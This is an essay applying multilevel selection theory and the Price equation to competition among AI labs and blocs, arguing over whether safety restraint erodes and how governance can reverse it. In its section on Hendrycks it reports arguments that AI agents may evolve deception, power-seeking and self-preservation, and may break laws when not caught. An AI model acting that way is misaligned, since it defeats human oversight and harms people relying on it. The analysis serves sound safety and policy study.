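# Multilevel selection and the AI race: does competition punish safety restraint, and can governance change that?

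## What safety restraint is, and how selection can act at several levels

Multilevel selection theory, which comes from evolutionary biology, holds that selection can act at several nested levels at once, such as among cells in an organism, among organisms in a group, and among groups in a larger population. Selection can favor a trait at one level and act against it at another. Biologists developed the theory mainly to explain why some animals help others even when this reduces their own chances of surviving or reproducing. Some writers now apply it to the AI race, the competition among companies and among their host nations to build the most capable artificial intelligence and profit from it. They argue that a company that slows down for safety loses ground to companies that do not, even where everyone would gain if all the companies slowed down.

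The competitors in this race form layers. A *lab*, such as OpenAI or Anthropic in the United States or DeepSeek in China, is a company or institute that develops frontier AI models, the most capable of their time. Teams inside a lab compete for staff and compute, the chips and electricity that AI needs. Labs compete inside a *bloc*, the set of labs under one government or binding agreement, and blocs compete with each other. A *level of selection* is the kind of unit (team, lab, bloc, nation) whose differences in success drive a change.

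*Safety restraint* means giving up some speed, capability or sales to lower the risk of serious harm from AI. A lab can delay a training run, the long computation that gives a new model its abilities, until its security or testing is adequate, though a rival may then finish first. A lab can also finish a model and give up revenue by withholding it from everyone or from all but a few chosen users. Or it can sell the model but refuse a particular use, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons, though the customer may then go to a competitor.

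Restraint, by definition, requires a lab to give something up. A lab that tests its models because customers pay more for a tested product is not showing restraint, nor is one that trains late because its chips arrived late. Restraint may eventually make up for what the lab gave up, by earning customers' trust or preventing an accident, but whether it does must be settled by evidence.

### The conditions for selection

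The logic of selection can apply to non-living things as well as living ones. In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. Individuals in a population must differ. The different types must survive and reproduce at different rates. Parents and offspring must resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations, so that success is heritable. The population evolves while all three conditions hold. Lewontin did not specify how inheritance must work, so it could be genetic or cultural. He also pointed out that if "individual" is replaced with "population", the same conditions describe how some populations spread at the expense of others.

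The same conditions can apply to organisations. Some firms test a product for a month before selling it, and others do not. If the firms that skip the testing win more customers, the practice affects success. Firms also pass practices on. A firm that tests this year will probably test next year, because new staff learn the routine. People who leave to found their own firms take it with them, and rivals copy the market leader. *Fitness* here is a unit's success in keeping, growing or spreading its practices, and one could measure it by the unit's later share of compute, customers or imitators. Inheritance is the weakest of the three conditions for organisations, because a board can drop a practice quickly.

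Lewontin also pointed out that selection does not require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria in a flask with more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster than the other. A practice's share of a booming industry can therefore shrink while every firm that follows it is growing, if other firms grow faster.

### Selection within groups and between groups

In an experiment with bacteria, selection acted in opposite directions at two levels. For *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009) engineered two strains of *E. coli*. One strain, the producers, makes a small molecule that leaks through cell membranes and switches on resistance to an antibiotic in any cell it enters. The nonproducers carry the same resistance gene but do not make the molecule. Making it slows a producer's growth, so a nonproducer near producers gets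 the protection without growing more slowly.

The experimenters mixed the strains in twelve proportions, from 0% to 100% producers, and grew each mixture in antibiotic for 12 to 13 hours. In the mixed cultures, the nonproducers grew faster. This is *within-group selection*, change that happens because some members of a group do better than others in the same group. But cultures that started with more producers ended up larger (correlation 0.988). This is *between-group selection*, change that happens because some groups do better than others.

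The experimenters then combined the ten mixed cultures of each trial. The producers' share of the total had risen by an average of 10.5 percentage points over 19 trials, although it had risen in none of the separate cultures. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It occurred because the cultures with a higher share of producers were larger and so counted for more in the total.

The result is fragile. If the cultures grow until they can grow no further, they all reach a similar size and the producers' advantage disappears. The cultures also have to start with different mixes of producers and nonproducers, and a single round of growth doesn't renew those differences. Chuang and colleagues solved this by diluting the pooled bacteria so heavily that each of 288 small wells started from a few cells. By chance, some wells then started with mostly producers and others with mostly nonproducers.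 After several rounds of diluting, growing and pooling, producers rose from 10 per cent of the population to more than 95 per cent. Between-group selection can therefore win decisively, but in this case the experimenters had to keep re-forming the groups.

### The dispute over group selection

For much of the twentieth century, biologists did not distinguish between these two processes. Gardner (2020) recounts in *Price's equation made clear* that many assumed that what was good for the species would evolve. The zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards gave the idea its best-known form in 1962. He argued that animals limit their own numbers, for instance by defending territories, and so avoid exhausting their food supply, and that groups that failed to do this died out.

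Restraint is hard to explain because a restrained animal has unrestrained neighbours. Lewontin compared the situation to a run on a bank. When the bank is short of funds, each depositor gains by rushing to withdraw, but if all of them rush, the bank closes and they all lose. Likewise, an animal that eats and breeds without limit does better than restrained members of its group. Selection within the group therefore cannot produce restraint, and Wynne-Edwards's side inferred that selection among groups must have produced it.

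George C. Williams, an American biologist, attacked that inference in 1966. He argued that selection on individuals already explained many of the supposed group adaptations. Animals age because selection favours breeding early, so there is no need to suppose that the old die to make room. Kin selection explained other cases, such as alarm calls, since an animal that helps its relatives helps copies of its own genes. Most of the case for group adaptations rested on populations regulating their own numbers, and Williams denied that they did so at all. Populations do crash, and nobody had an independent way to determine the "optimal" number.

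Lewontin largely agreed, and added that whole groups die out or found new groups much more slowly than individuals breed, so selection among groups has fewer chances to act. A single selfish mutant or immigrant is also enough to start the decay of a restrained group. He thought selection among groups occurred, but only under restricted conditions. Most biologists of the time came to regard it as weak or unnecessary.

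The revival began with a general equation for selection that George Price published in 1970 and extended in 1972. W. D. Hamilton, the founder of kin selection theory, used it in 1975 to separate selection within groups from selection between them. The equation does not imply that either is stronger. Gardner and others concluded from it that kin selection and group selection are two descriptions of the same process, though some theorists still contest this.

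The review *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* describes experiments on flour beetles in which selecting whole groups for larger or smaller population size succeeded, while selecting individuals had no effect. It also describes William Muir's experiment with laying hens. Muir put each family of hens in a nine-bird cage and kept or rejected the whole family according to how its cage performed. Deaths fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to 8.8 per cent in the sixth. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* (Tiokhin, Panchanathan and colleagues, 2023) explains that breeding from the best individual layers can fail badly because the hens that lay most also peck and cannibalise the others. Muir's result is strong evidence that group selection works when someone imposes it, but much weaker evidence about what happens when no one does.

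In the 1990s the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson argued, most fully in their 1998 book *Unto Others*, that biologists had gone too far in rejecting group selection. Their theory of multilevel selection drops the old assumption that the good of the group prevails. Instead, the outcome depends on the relative strength of selection at each level, which has to be worked out case by case. The dispute continues, and Martins and Nomura (2026), in *Beyond formal equivalence*, a review of 94 studies of the models, argue that the two sides often answer different questions. Some want to know which entities succeed or fail because of their traits. Others want to know which entities carry adaptations, meaning features that selection has shaped for a function. A group can succeed or fail because of its traits without having adaptations of its own.

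### Groups as settings and groups as units

"Group selection" can also refer to two different ways of counting, which biologists label MLS1 and MLS2. In MLS1, the researcher counts individuals to see how common a trait becomes among them. Groups matter because the other members of an individual's group affect how well it does. The *E. coli* experiment is of this type because its final count was of cells. In MLS2, the researcher counts the groups themselves and tracks which of them persist, split, found new groups or die out.

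One of Lewontin's examples fits MLS2, though he wrote before the label existed. The myxoma virus, introduced to Australia to control rabbits, at first killed more than 99 per cent of the rabbits it infected. Later strains taken from the wild were milder, even in laboratory rabbits with no acquired resistance. Mosquitoes carry the virus between rabbits but do not bite dead ones. Each infected rabbit holds a separate population of virus, which dies with its host. Milder viruses had no advantage over others in the same rabbit, but they became common because the deadliest populations went extinct before they could spread.

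Theorists disagree about whether MLS1 and MLS2 are separate processes, but Martins and Nomura keep the distinction because using it requires writers to specify what is changing. For AI, an MLS1 claim would be about the share of labs that show restraint, and an MLS2 claim would be about the rise and fall of whole blocs.

Selection can also act on human groups through *cultural group selection*, the spread of norms and institutions because the groups that hold them grow, survive or attract more imitators. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine*, a study of fishing communities, says this requires groups to have different cultural states, and those states to spread between groups at different rates. A visible practice, such as using a boat radio, can spread because neighbours see the antenna and copy it. Outsiders can't see a good bookkeeping system, so it may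 spread only because groups without one tend to fail. Tiokhin and colleagues also list warfare, and migration to better-run groups, as mechanisms.

Imitation somewhat weakens Lewontin's argument about speed, because a group can abandon its practices by copying another group's, without dying out. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, accepts that cultural groups compete, but finds it unclear whether the process needs the conformism and readiness to punish norm-breakers that existing models assume. People seem to evaluate and redesign their institutions with their own interests in mind, which seems much closer to politics than to blind selection. Success in competition between groups also does not guarantee good outcomes. Tiokhin and colleagues give the example of despotic regimes that rise because their institutions help them dominate more democratic neighbours.

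### The Price equation

Price's equation puts all of this into one line of accounts. In words: the change in a trait's average equals the change due to selection plus the change due to transmission. In symbols, following Gardner:

Δz̄ = Cov(wᵢ, zᵢ) + E(wᵢ Δzᵢ)

The letter i labels the units, which may be animals, firms or anything else one can count at two moments. The amount of the trait in unit i is zᵢ, the average over all units is z̄, and Δz̄ is the change in that average between the two moments. The fitness of unit i, wᵢ, is its later share of the population (counting its descendants) divided by its earlier share, so a unit whose share stays the same has a fitness of 1. Δzᵢ is the change in the trait from unit i to its descendants, or to its own later self. E is an average weighted by each unit's earlier share.

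The selection term is the covariance, Cov, which measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. It is positive if units with more of the trait tend to gain share, negative if they tend to lose it, and zero if all units have the same amount of the trait or the same fitness. The other term, *transmission*, covers every change inside units that persist or between parents and offspring.

Suppose two firms each hold half a market. One tests its products for six weeks and the other for two, so the average is four. A year later, the firm that tests longer holds 40 per cent of the market and the other holds 60 per cent, which gives fitnesses of 0.8 and 1.2. The selection term is minus 0.4 weeks. If both firms also added a week of testing during that year because of a scandal, the transmission term is plus 1 week. The average therefore rises from 4 weeks to 4.6, even though competition favoured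 the firm that tested less.

The derivation requires no assumptions about how the world works. The later average is the sum of each unit's later share times its later trait. A unit's later share is its earlier share times wᵢ, and its later trait is zᵢ + Δzᵢ. Subtracting the earlier average leaves E(wᵢzᵢ) − E(zᵢ) + E(wᵢΔzᵢ). Because shares must add up to one, average fitness is 1, so the first two terms together are, by definition, the covariance of wᵢ and zᵢ.

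When the units live in groups, the selection term splits in two:

Cov(wᵢ, zᵢ) = Cov(Wⱼ, Zⱼ) + E[Cov(wⱼₖ, zⱼₖ)]

Here wⱼₖ and zⱼₖ are the fitness and trait of member k in group j, and Wⱼ and Zⱼ are their averages in group j. The first term on the right is between-group selection, which measures whether groups with more of the trait have higher average fitness. The second is within-group selection, which is the covariance between fitness and trait among the members of each group, averaged over the groups with larger groups counting for more. The transmission term is unchanged.

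Chuang and colleagues illustrate their paradox with three imaginary cultures of equal size, in which producers make up 75, 50 and 25 per cent. The cultures grow 4.5-fold, 3-fold and 1.5-fold. The producers' share drops by five points in each culture, but their overall share rises from 50 to 53.3 per cent. In the equation, the between-group term is plus 8.3 points and the within-group term is minus 5, which add up to the 3.3-point rise. If the three cultures had grown equally, or had all started with 50 per cent producers, the between-group term would have been zero and the producers' overall share would have fallen to 45 per cent.

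Tiokhin and colleagues write each covariance as the variance of the trait times a slope, which is the gain or loss in fitness for each extra unit of the trait. This separates two ways in which between-group selection can fail: groups may be too alike, or the differences between them may not affect their success. Altruism can then be defined as a trait with a negative slope within groups and a positive slope between them.

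The equation predicts nothing because it is an identity, true of any population whatever happens to it. One group of critics compared it to a footballer explaining that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to hear exactly that. That reply is fair if the equation is meant to define selection, but we can't derive next year's fitnesses from an identity, so forecasting them requires a model of the process.

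The split by itself also does not show what causes what. Martins and Nomura stress that a between-group term can contain the effects of selection on individuals. Suppose good accounts help only the firms that keep them, and one of two towns has more such firms. That town will grow faster, and the between-group term will be positive, although being in one town rather than the other gave no firm an advantage. Contextual analysis deals with this case by testing whether a group's average trait affects a member's success once the member's own trait is held fixed. In the two towns, it would not. Gardner objects that this method keeps the individual as the unit of selection throughout, and so does not measure group selection in the traditional sense.

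## The case that competition selects against restraint

A lab that holds back a model for three months of safety tests is the only one to bear the losses from the delay. If the tests prevent an accident that would have turned the public against AI, every lab benefits, including those that tested nothing. Meanwhile, the delayed lab's rivals can sell their products and spend the revenue on compute and staff. Over time, the unrestrained labs make up more of the industry, and newcomers imitate them because of their growth. Restraint then covaries negatively with fitness among labs, so the selection term of the Price equation lowers average restraint.

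Competition can select against restraint even if nobody is reckless. The heads of all the labs may want a slower race, and each may still be right that slowing down alone would let someone else take the lead.

### Firms and militaries

The machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued from the field's history that competition had been eroding safety for years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by searching over 200 million moves a second, following explicit rules that people could read and check. Two decades later, AlphaZero taught itself chess and other games by playing against itself, and its reasoning was much harder to inspect. Large language models then acquired abilities that their developers discovered only after release. Within days of ChatGPT's launch, users had got it to explain how to build a bomb. At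 each step, Hendrycks argues, developers gave up some oversight because they were competing to build the most impressive system. He grants that safety has some commercial value but thinks the demand for performance outweighs it.

This history is weak evidence about restraint. The field moved to methods that work better and are harder to inspect, but the history includes no lab that lost ground because it held back. Deep Blue's methods fell out of use because they could do less, and researchers might have dropped them even without competitors.

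Hendrycks makes a better argument about AI agents, programs that pursue goals with little supervision. He compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught. The second agent has every option the first has, plus some illegal ones. It may rarely break the law, but it will do better when breaking it helps. The same reasoning seems to apply to labs. A lab that has ruled out certain sales or training runs has fewer options than its rivals, so it can at best match them. This holds only if nobody outside the lab reacts to the difference. If customers or courts punish the less restrained labs, the extra options may be worth nothing.

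Hendrycks argues that the people nominally in control of labs often have to do whatever keeps them competitive, so most of their choices reflect competition and few reflect what would be safest. For this reason he sees little use in distinguishing artificial selection, where a breeder chooses, from natural selection, where nobody does. This seems too strong as a general claim, because a lab with a long lead or patient investors has more room to choose than one that is about to run out of money.

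He illustrates the military version of the argument with a hypothetical case. A government at war estimates a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its weapons if it gives AI more authority over them. If it refuses while the enemy goes ahead, it is certain to lose the war. Because warring sides often see war as a struggle for survival, rational leaders may take the risk, even though losing control could mean human extinction.

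If handing over authority guaranteed victory, it would be the better choice for any leader who thought losing control was less than ten times as bad as losing the war. The enemy can reason the same way. If both sides hand over authority, neither gains an advantage, and the chance that at least one loses control is 19 per cent, assuming the two risks are independent. The figures have no empirical basis, so the example shows only that handing over authority can be rational for each side.

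As a remedy, Hendrycks proposes that companies and nations cooperate on a scale that would "extinguish competitive pressures". In his 2025 textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, he still lists competition among developers and among nations as a danger, and names the resulting erosion of safety standards as one way societies could fail to handle AI safely.

### AI agents and labs are different units

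The claim in the title of Hendrycks's 2023 paper is about AI agents. In his argument, AI systems vary, spread and disappear, and an agent's fitness is how widely people and other AIs use, copy or imitate it. He expects deception, power-seeking and self-preservation to spread because these traits make an agent harder to switch off or better at getting resources. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes the pressures on such systems in more detail. The most important today is gradient descent, which adjusts a model step by step during training so that it scores better on a chosen objective. Developers and users also discard systems that perform badly after release, and this pressure could matter more in future.

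Either claim could be true without the other. Labs could race recklessly and still produce obedient agents, and a single lab with no rivals could release a million agents that compete with each other for users. Hendrycks connects the two claims by arguing that nobody would stop selection among agents because companies adopt whichever agents help them beat other companies. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich find his argument "not compelling as it stands", but they are criticizing the claim about agents.

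*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) splits the within-group term of the two-level Price equation into a part for human members and a part for AI members, and adds terms for the interaction between the two. It treats the AI agents a company uses as members of the company, like its employees, so they belong one level below the company itself.

### Darwinian demons

The entrepreneur Kristian Rönn extends the argument to nations in *Darwinian Traps and Existential Risks*, an essay summarising his book *The Darwinian Trap*. Rönn runs a company that develops technology for tracking the location of AI chips. He uses the term "Darwinian demon" for a selection pressure that drives short-sighted behaviour and so causes widespread harm over time. When one social media platform introduces infinite scrolling and its users stay longer, rival platforms have to follow. A fishery that keeps to its quota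 when the others do not gives up short-term profit and still loses its future catch.

According to Rönn, if nobody enforces cooperation, defectors thrive at the expense of cooperators, who gradually switch until everyone defects. This follows if everyone competes in a single pool, but it need not if cooperators are concentrated in some groups and those groups do better. Rönn recognises this, and uses the term "Darwinian angels" for pressures that favour mutually beneficial cooperation.

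In the Clearer Thinking podcast interview *Darwinian Demons* (2025), he applies the idea to AI labs, arguing that a lab that pauses will find it harder to attract money and talent. He points out that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a statement ranking the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but none signed the open letter calling for a pause that appeared at about the same time. He also suspects some rationalisation. If each lab believes it is the responsible one, each can justify testing less on the grounds that this makes the responsible lab more likely to win.

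The signatures fit Rönn's explanation, but they could also reflect a sincere belief that a pause would not work. Because none of these labs paused, the episode can only show what their heads expected to lose by pausing. Selection would require a lab to hold back and then fall behind.

Rönn's other example is the OpenAI board's dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. As he tells it, the board doubted Altman's honesty, which had implications for safety, and Altman got his job back by threatening to take the best employees to Microsoft, which was funding the company. Rönn concludes that money wins in the end. But this contest took place inside a single lab, so it provides little evidence about whether restrained labs lose to unrestrained ones. If OpenAI became less restrained as a result, the change would count as transmission in the industry's Price equation, because the lab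 survived and changed its own policy.

Rönn argues that a state cannot simply opt out of an arms race. The scientists at Los Alamos believed they were racing Germany to the atomic bomb, and he sees the United States and China in the same position over AI. He also expects something like tax havens, where some countries might drop safety rules, including the requirement that a human approve important decisions, to attract AI companies. Companies would then be selecting among countries' laws when they chose where to operate. If he is right, a national safety law would face the same kind of pressure as a lab's safety policy.

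### Williams' rule

David Sloan Wilson's *Williams' Rule and Its Relevance for Positive Change Efforts* (2024) provides a general principle behind these examples. Wilson separates two claims in George Williams' 1966 attack on group selection. The theoretical claim was that features that serve a group can evolve only through selection between groups, and that selection within groups tends to work against them. The empirical claim was that selection between groups is almost always the weaker force. Wilson thinks the evidence has overturned the empirical claim, but that the theoretical one has held up. He calls the theoretical claim Williams' rule and extends it to any number of levels. An adaptation at a given level requires selection at that level, and selection among the units below tends to undermine it.

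The rule holds because selection rewards relative success, and one way to get ahead is to hold others back, as the most productive laying hens did by pecking their cage-mates. A breeder selected the hens, but Wilson's former student Omar Eldakar found a similar conflict in water striders, insects that hunt on the surface of ponds and streams. Some males harass females and others leave them alone. Eldakar set up groups of six males and six females with different mixes of the two kinds of male. Within each group, the aggressive males had a decisive advantage in mating. But groups with mostly passive males were more productive, since unharassed females could feed and lay eggs. Because both effects were strong, both kinds of male persisted, although every group would have done best with only passive males. Selection at the lower level can thus do lasting harm to groups even when it doesn't eliminate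 their more restrained members.

Wilson uses the rule to criticise the idea that a system works well because its parts do. People and firms can pursue successful strategies without making their market or city successful as a whole. By the same reasoning, an industry of AI labs that are all good at surviving could be terrible at avoiding disasters. Wilson also follows Williams in placing the burden of proof on anyone who claims that an adaptation exists at a higher level. Someone who expects the industry to develop shared restraint by itself would have to show that selection acts among whole sets of labs, and strongly enough to outweigh the competition inside each set.

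Williams' rule is about adaptations, however, and labs may be restrained for reasons unrelated to selection, such as a founder's insistence or a court order. The rule gives us reason to expect such restraint to erode if it makes a lab lose ground to competitors, but we can't infer from it how fast. "Tends to undermine" also leaves open that selection at the higher level may win, which Wilson thinks often happens in human cultural evolution. The rule therefore supports the claim that competition pushes against restraint more than the claim that restraint will lose out.

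### Which competition is "between groups"?

What counts as a "group" or an "individual" depends on the level being studied, and changing the level can reverse the argument. A lab is a group of staff but also an individual competitor in its industry, just as a nation is a group of labs but also an individual among nations. Competition between OpenAI and Anthropic is therefore between-group selection in a study of the teams inside them, but within-group selection in a study of the American AI industry.

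Competition between labs is between-group selection, which can favour cooperation among colleagues in the same lab. Colleagues who share their results and don't fight over chips probably make their lab faster, so this kind of cooperation is no reason to expect restraint.

Wilson illustrates the point with Monopoly. In an ordinary game, the players try to bankrupt each other. In a tournament where the trophy goes to the team that develops its real estate fastest, teammates have good reason to help each other but no reason to help another team. Hendrycks gives the harsher example of chimpanzees, which cooperate within their own troop and attack other troops without mercy.

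Wilson compares fitness at one level after another. Fitness differences among cells in a body can produce cancer, those among members of a group can produce bullying and free-riding, and those among groups can produce war. Cooperation between groups would need selection among groups of groups. The table's entries are inferences from applying his method to AI.

| Competitors | What the competition tends to reward | Who may bear the cost |
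|---|---|---|
| Teams in a lab | Winning compute and credit from other teams | The lab |
| Labs in a bloc | Teamwork inside the lab, speed against other labs | The bloc |
| Blocs in the world | Cooperation among the bloc's labs, strength against other blocs | The world |

Competition between labs can therefore favour some kinds of caution. If one team wants to ship a product that would embarrass the whole company, a lab whose managers can stop it will probably do better than one whose managers can't. The argument that competition selects against restraint applies to caution that protects people outside the lab but hurts the lab itself.

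A bloc can also have two kinds of traits. *Multi-level selection in biology* (Ellis, 2013) adopts the philosopher Samir Okasha's distinction between selection based on the traits of a group's members and selection based on traits of the group itself. The share of restrained labs in a bloc is the first kind, because it only totals what individual labs do, while a law that binds all the labs is a trait of the bloc itself.

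### An illustration with two blocs

The example below uses invented numbers and does not describe any real country. It follows the form of the equation Harré uses for firms, but the trait is restraint instead of performance. Harré treats a firm's routines as the counterpart of genes, and a restrained lab's safety testing would be one such routine.

Two blocs have four labs each, all of the same size. Three labs in bloc A are restrained and one in bloc B is, so half of all the labs are restrained. Over one period, each lab grows by a factor that serves as its fitness:

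fitness = 1 + b × (restrained share of the lab's bloc) − c (only if the lab is restrained)

The benefit that members of a bloc share if all of them are restrained, perhaps through fewer accidents and more public trust, is b, and c is what a member individually loses by being restrained. In this example, b is 0.6 and c is 0.2.

| | Bloc A | Bloc B |
|---|---|---|
| Restrained share at the start | 75% | 25% |
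| Fitness of a restrained lab | 1.25 | 0.95 |
| Fitness of an unrestrained lab | 1.45 | 1.15 |
| Average fitness | 1.30 | 1.10 |
| Restrained share afterwards | 72.1% | 21.6% |

Bloc A grows faster than bloc B, and even its restrained labs outgrow every lab in bloc B. But within each bloc, unrestrained labs grow faster than restrained ones, because all labs in a bloc share the benefit of restraint while only the restrained labs give up growth to provide it.

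The between-bloc term is the covariance between a bloc's restrained share and its average fitness. Bloc A is 0.25 above the mean in restraint and 0.1 above it in fitness, while bloc B is equally far below on both, so the term is 0.25 × 0.1 = +0.025. Within each bloc, the variance in restraint is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Being restrained lowers fitness by 0.2, so the within-bloc term is −0.2 × 0.1875 = −0.0375. The two terms add up to −0.0125. Because these fitnesses are growth factors averaging 1.2, we divide by 1.2 to get the change in the restrained share, about −0.0104. The restrained share of the industry, measured by size, falls from 50 per cent to about 49.0 per cent.

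This small change of one percentage point accumulates. If the same rule applies for ten periods and no lab changes its policy, bloc A, the more restrained bloc, ends up with about 83 per cent of the industry. Restraint still declines, to 38 per cent of bloc A and 32 per cent of the industry as a whole.

Each lab would grow by a factor of 1.4 if all were restrained, but only 1.0 if none were. Yet a restrained lab in bloc A would raise its own fitness from 1.25 to 1.30 by dropping its restraint. The gain is only 0.05 because the lab would also lose its share of the benefit its restraint created. Each of the other three labs in the bloc would lose 0.15.

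### When restraint would spread

The example yields a general condition. Call the total variance in restraint V, and let F be assortment, the share of that variance that lies between blocs. A bloc's average fitness rises by b − c as its restrained share goes from none to all, so the between-bloc term is (b − c) × F × V. The within-bloc term is −c × (1 − F) × V. Their sum is

V × (F × b − c)

so restraint spreads only if F × b exceeds c. In the example, V is 0.25 and the variance between the blocs is 0.0625, which makes F equal to 0.25. F × b is then 0.15, less than the cost of 0.2. With the same b and c, restraint would spread if F were above one third.

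A restrained lab loses c wherever it is, but its restraint doesn't help restraint spread if restrained and unrestrained labs benefit equally. F measures how much restrained labs are grouped with one another. Hamilton's rule for kin selection has the same form, with the animals' relatedness in place of F.

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) reports a simulation with a similar result. The simulated people can avoid AI, use it to complement their own work, or let it substitute for that work. Using AI as a complement benefits the group but costs the individual. When everyone can learn from everyone else, substitution takes over. Complementary use spreads only if people learn almost entirely from members of their own group, above about 0.9 on a scale where 1 means they never learn from outsiders. The model concerns users of AI, not labs, but the mechanism seems relevant.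 Labs in different countries can copy each other's products and methods, which lowers F to the extent that it makes the blocs more alike.

Wilson would object to the claim that group-beneficial behavior cannot spread when assortment is low. He argues that early models of altruism made high assortment look essential because they assumed that helping reduced the helper's fitness. If providing a group benefit reduces the provider's fitness little or not at all, random differences between groups are enough for the behavior to spread. His example is collective decision-making in African buffalo herds, whose members are not closely related.

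The condition above supports his view. If we sorted a large number of labs at random into blocs of four, F would be 0.25 on average (Wilson's own scale sets random sorting at zero). Restraint would then spread at any cost below 0.15, which is the share of the benefit that a restrained lab in a bloc of four receives itself. So competition may well preserve low-cost measures, such as telling other labs about a security flaw, while eliminating six-month delays. In larger blocs, this threshold is lower because a restrained lab gets back less of the benefit and random sorting produces smaller differences between blocs. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of competing labs, also finds that more labs strengthen the push to race, and that restraint by one lab achieves much less than a common rule.

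The example's result depends heavily on the labs inside each bloc differing from one another and on each bloc keeping the whole benefit of its own restraint. If the labs within each bloc were all alike, the within-bloc term would disappear. If the benefit went to labs everywhere, bloc A would bear more of the burden of restraint for the same gain, and the between-bloc term would turn negative too.

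## The case that higher-level governance can reverse the pressure

Restraint declined in the two-bloc example because F × b, at 0.15, was smaller than c, at 0.2. A government can change these numbers. Fining labs that skip safety tests lowers c, the gap in growth between restrained and unrestrained labs, and binding all its labs to the same rule raises F. Large enough changes will stop the decline in restraint and may even reverse it.

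The usual name for this is shifting the level of selection, but the phrase can mean three things.

A group can suppress competition among its members. The members still differ, but their differences no longer affect how well each does compared with the others, so the within-group term shrinks towards zero. *Generalizing the core design principles for the efficacy of groups* (Wilson, Ostrom and Cox, 2013) gives the example of a dangerous job that the group needs done. If public-spirited members always volunteer, they will tend to die sooner than the rest. Drawing straws gives everyone the same risk, so public spirit is no longer a handicap.

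A group can also become uniform, so that the only differences left are between it and other groups. In the limiting case that Wilson and colleagues describe, altruists and selfish individuals live in entirely separate groups, so even extreme altruism can spread.

Or the members can become parts of a new unit that grows, persists or fails as a whole. Single cells went through this change when they evolved into multicellular organisms.

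A policy can do one of these things without the others. For example, labs can still differ in how careful they are if they face fines, and they can still compete on price under a uniform safety rule.

### The two blocs under different policies

In the example, restraint spreads under any policy that reduces the growth a lab loses through restraint to less than 0.15. Suppose a fund outside the industry pays each restrained lab enough to add 0.1 to its growth. The net loss is then 0.1, and the restrained share of the industry rises over one period from 50 to 51 per cent. As with the bacteria, the share still falls inside each group, from 75 to 73.6 per cent in bloc A and from 25 to 23.3 per cent in bloc B. The overall share rises because bloc A grows faster. A fine that narrows the growth gap by the same amount has nearly the same effect.

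The gain is temporary, however. If the subsidy continues and no lab changes its policy, the restrained share peaks at about 55 per cent after seven periods and then declines. By then bloc A has about four fifths of the industry and little left to gain from bloc B, while its own unrestrained labs are still outgrowing the restrained ones. Chuang and colleagues prevented this decline by re-forming their groups of bacteria, but a government can't keep reshuffling labs between countries. To prevent it, a government would need a subsidy or fine worth the full 0.2, which leaves unrestrained labs with no advantage.

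Now suppose that bloc A passes a law binding all four of its labs to restraint, and the one restrained lab in bloc B abandons it. Half of the labs are still restrained, but F has risen from 0.25 to 1. Every lab in bloc A grows by a factor of 1.4 and every lab in bloc B by 1.0. The restrained share rises from 50 to 58.3 per cent in one period, and selection within blocs no longer reduces it because all the labs in each bloc follow the same policy. In the Price equation, the law's first effect is transmission, because the fourth lab in bloc A survives and changes its policy. Selection follows when bloc A outgrows bloc B.

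This works only if bloc A keeps enough of the benefit. If its restraint prevents accidents that would have hurt labs everywhere, every lab receives the same 0.3, which is half of b because half of the labs are restrained. Labs in bloc A then grow by 1.1 and labs in bloc B by 1.3, and the restrained share falls to 45.8 per cent. Restraint spreads only if more than c/b of the benefit, here one third, stays in the bloc that produces it. Customers' trust in a country's own labs might stay in that country, but the benefit of avoiding a worldwide catastrophe would go to labs everywhere.

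| Policy | What changes | Restrained share after one period (from 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 49.0% |
| Subsidy of 0.1 for restrained labs | c falls to 0.1 | 51.0% |
| Rule binds all of bloc A; no lab in bloc B is restrained | F rises to 1 | 58.3% |
| Same rule, but all labs share the benefit | F rises to 1, but bloc A has no benefit of its own | 45.8% |

The rule also needs enforcement. A lab in bloc A that secretly drops its restraint raises its own growth from 1.40 to 1.45. If the lab cares only about its own growth, an expected penalty above 0.05 will deter it. If inspectors catch only one violation in ten, the fine has to exceed 0.5. But the violation also lowers the growth of the other three labs to 1.25, so the violator grows 0.2 faster than they do. If newcomers imitate the fastest-growing lab, the expected penalty has to reach 0.2 to stop cheating from spreading.

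The labs of bloc A might create a new unit by merging, or by handing their largest training runs to a joint body with its own budget and the power to admit members. Other labs could then join. If only members receive the benefit, a lab in bloc B has good reason to join, because it would grow by 1.4 inside and 1.0 outside. If the benefit spreads worldwide, the same lab would stay out, because it would grow by 1.3 outside and only 1.175 as the fifth restrained lab.

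### Cells, organisms and blocs

Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, defines a major transition as an event in which previously independent individuals form a cooperative group that becomes an individual itself. Cells formed organisms this way, and solitary insects formed colonies with a queen and workers. In both cases the parts mostly stopped reproducing on their own. A skin cell leaves no descendants outside the body, so what benefits the body almost always benefits the cell's genes.

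The first multicellular organisms formed when a single cell divided and its offspring stayed attached, so their cells were genetically identical and had no conflicting interests. Conflict arose later, when bodies grew large enough for mutations to accumulate. A cancer is a line of mutated cells that harms the body as it multiplies, and bodies have evolved defences against it. Insect colonies have a similar problem because workers in many ant, bee and wasp species can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into males. Workers often prevent each other from reproducing, which biologists call worker policing. Bourke argues that reducing such conflicts allowed colonies to become larger and more productive, which made conflict easier to control.

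Wilson and colleagues describe major transitions as rare and momentous. Insects evolved colonies with sterile workers only about a dozen times, but those colonies now make up more than half of all insect biomass. They also describe the transitions as never complete, because some selection among members continues even in the most cooperative group. By this analogy, a bloc that succeeded in restraining its labs would still need to police them permanently.

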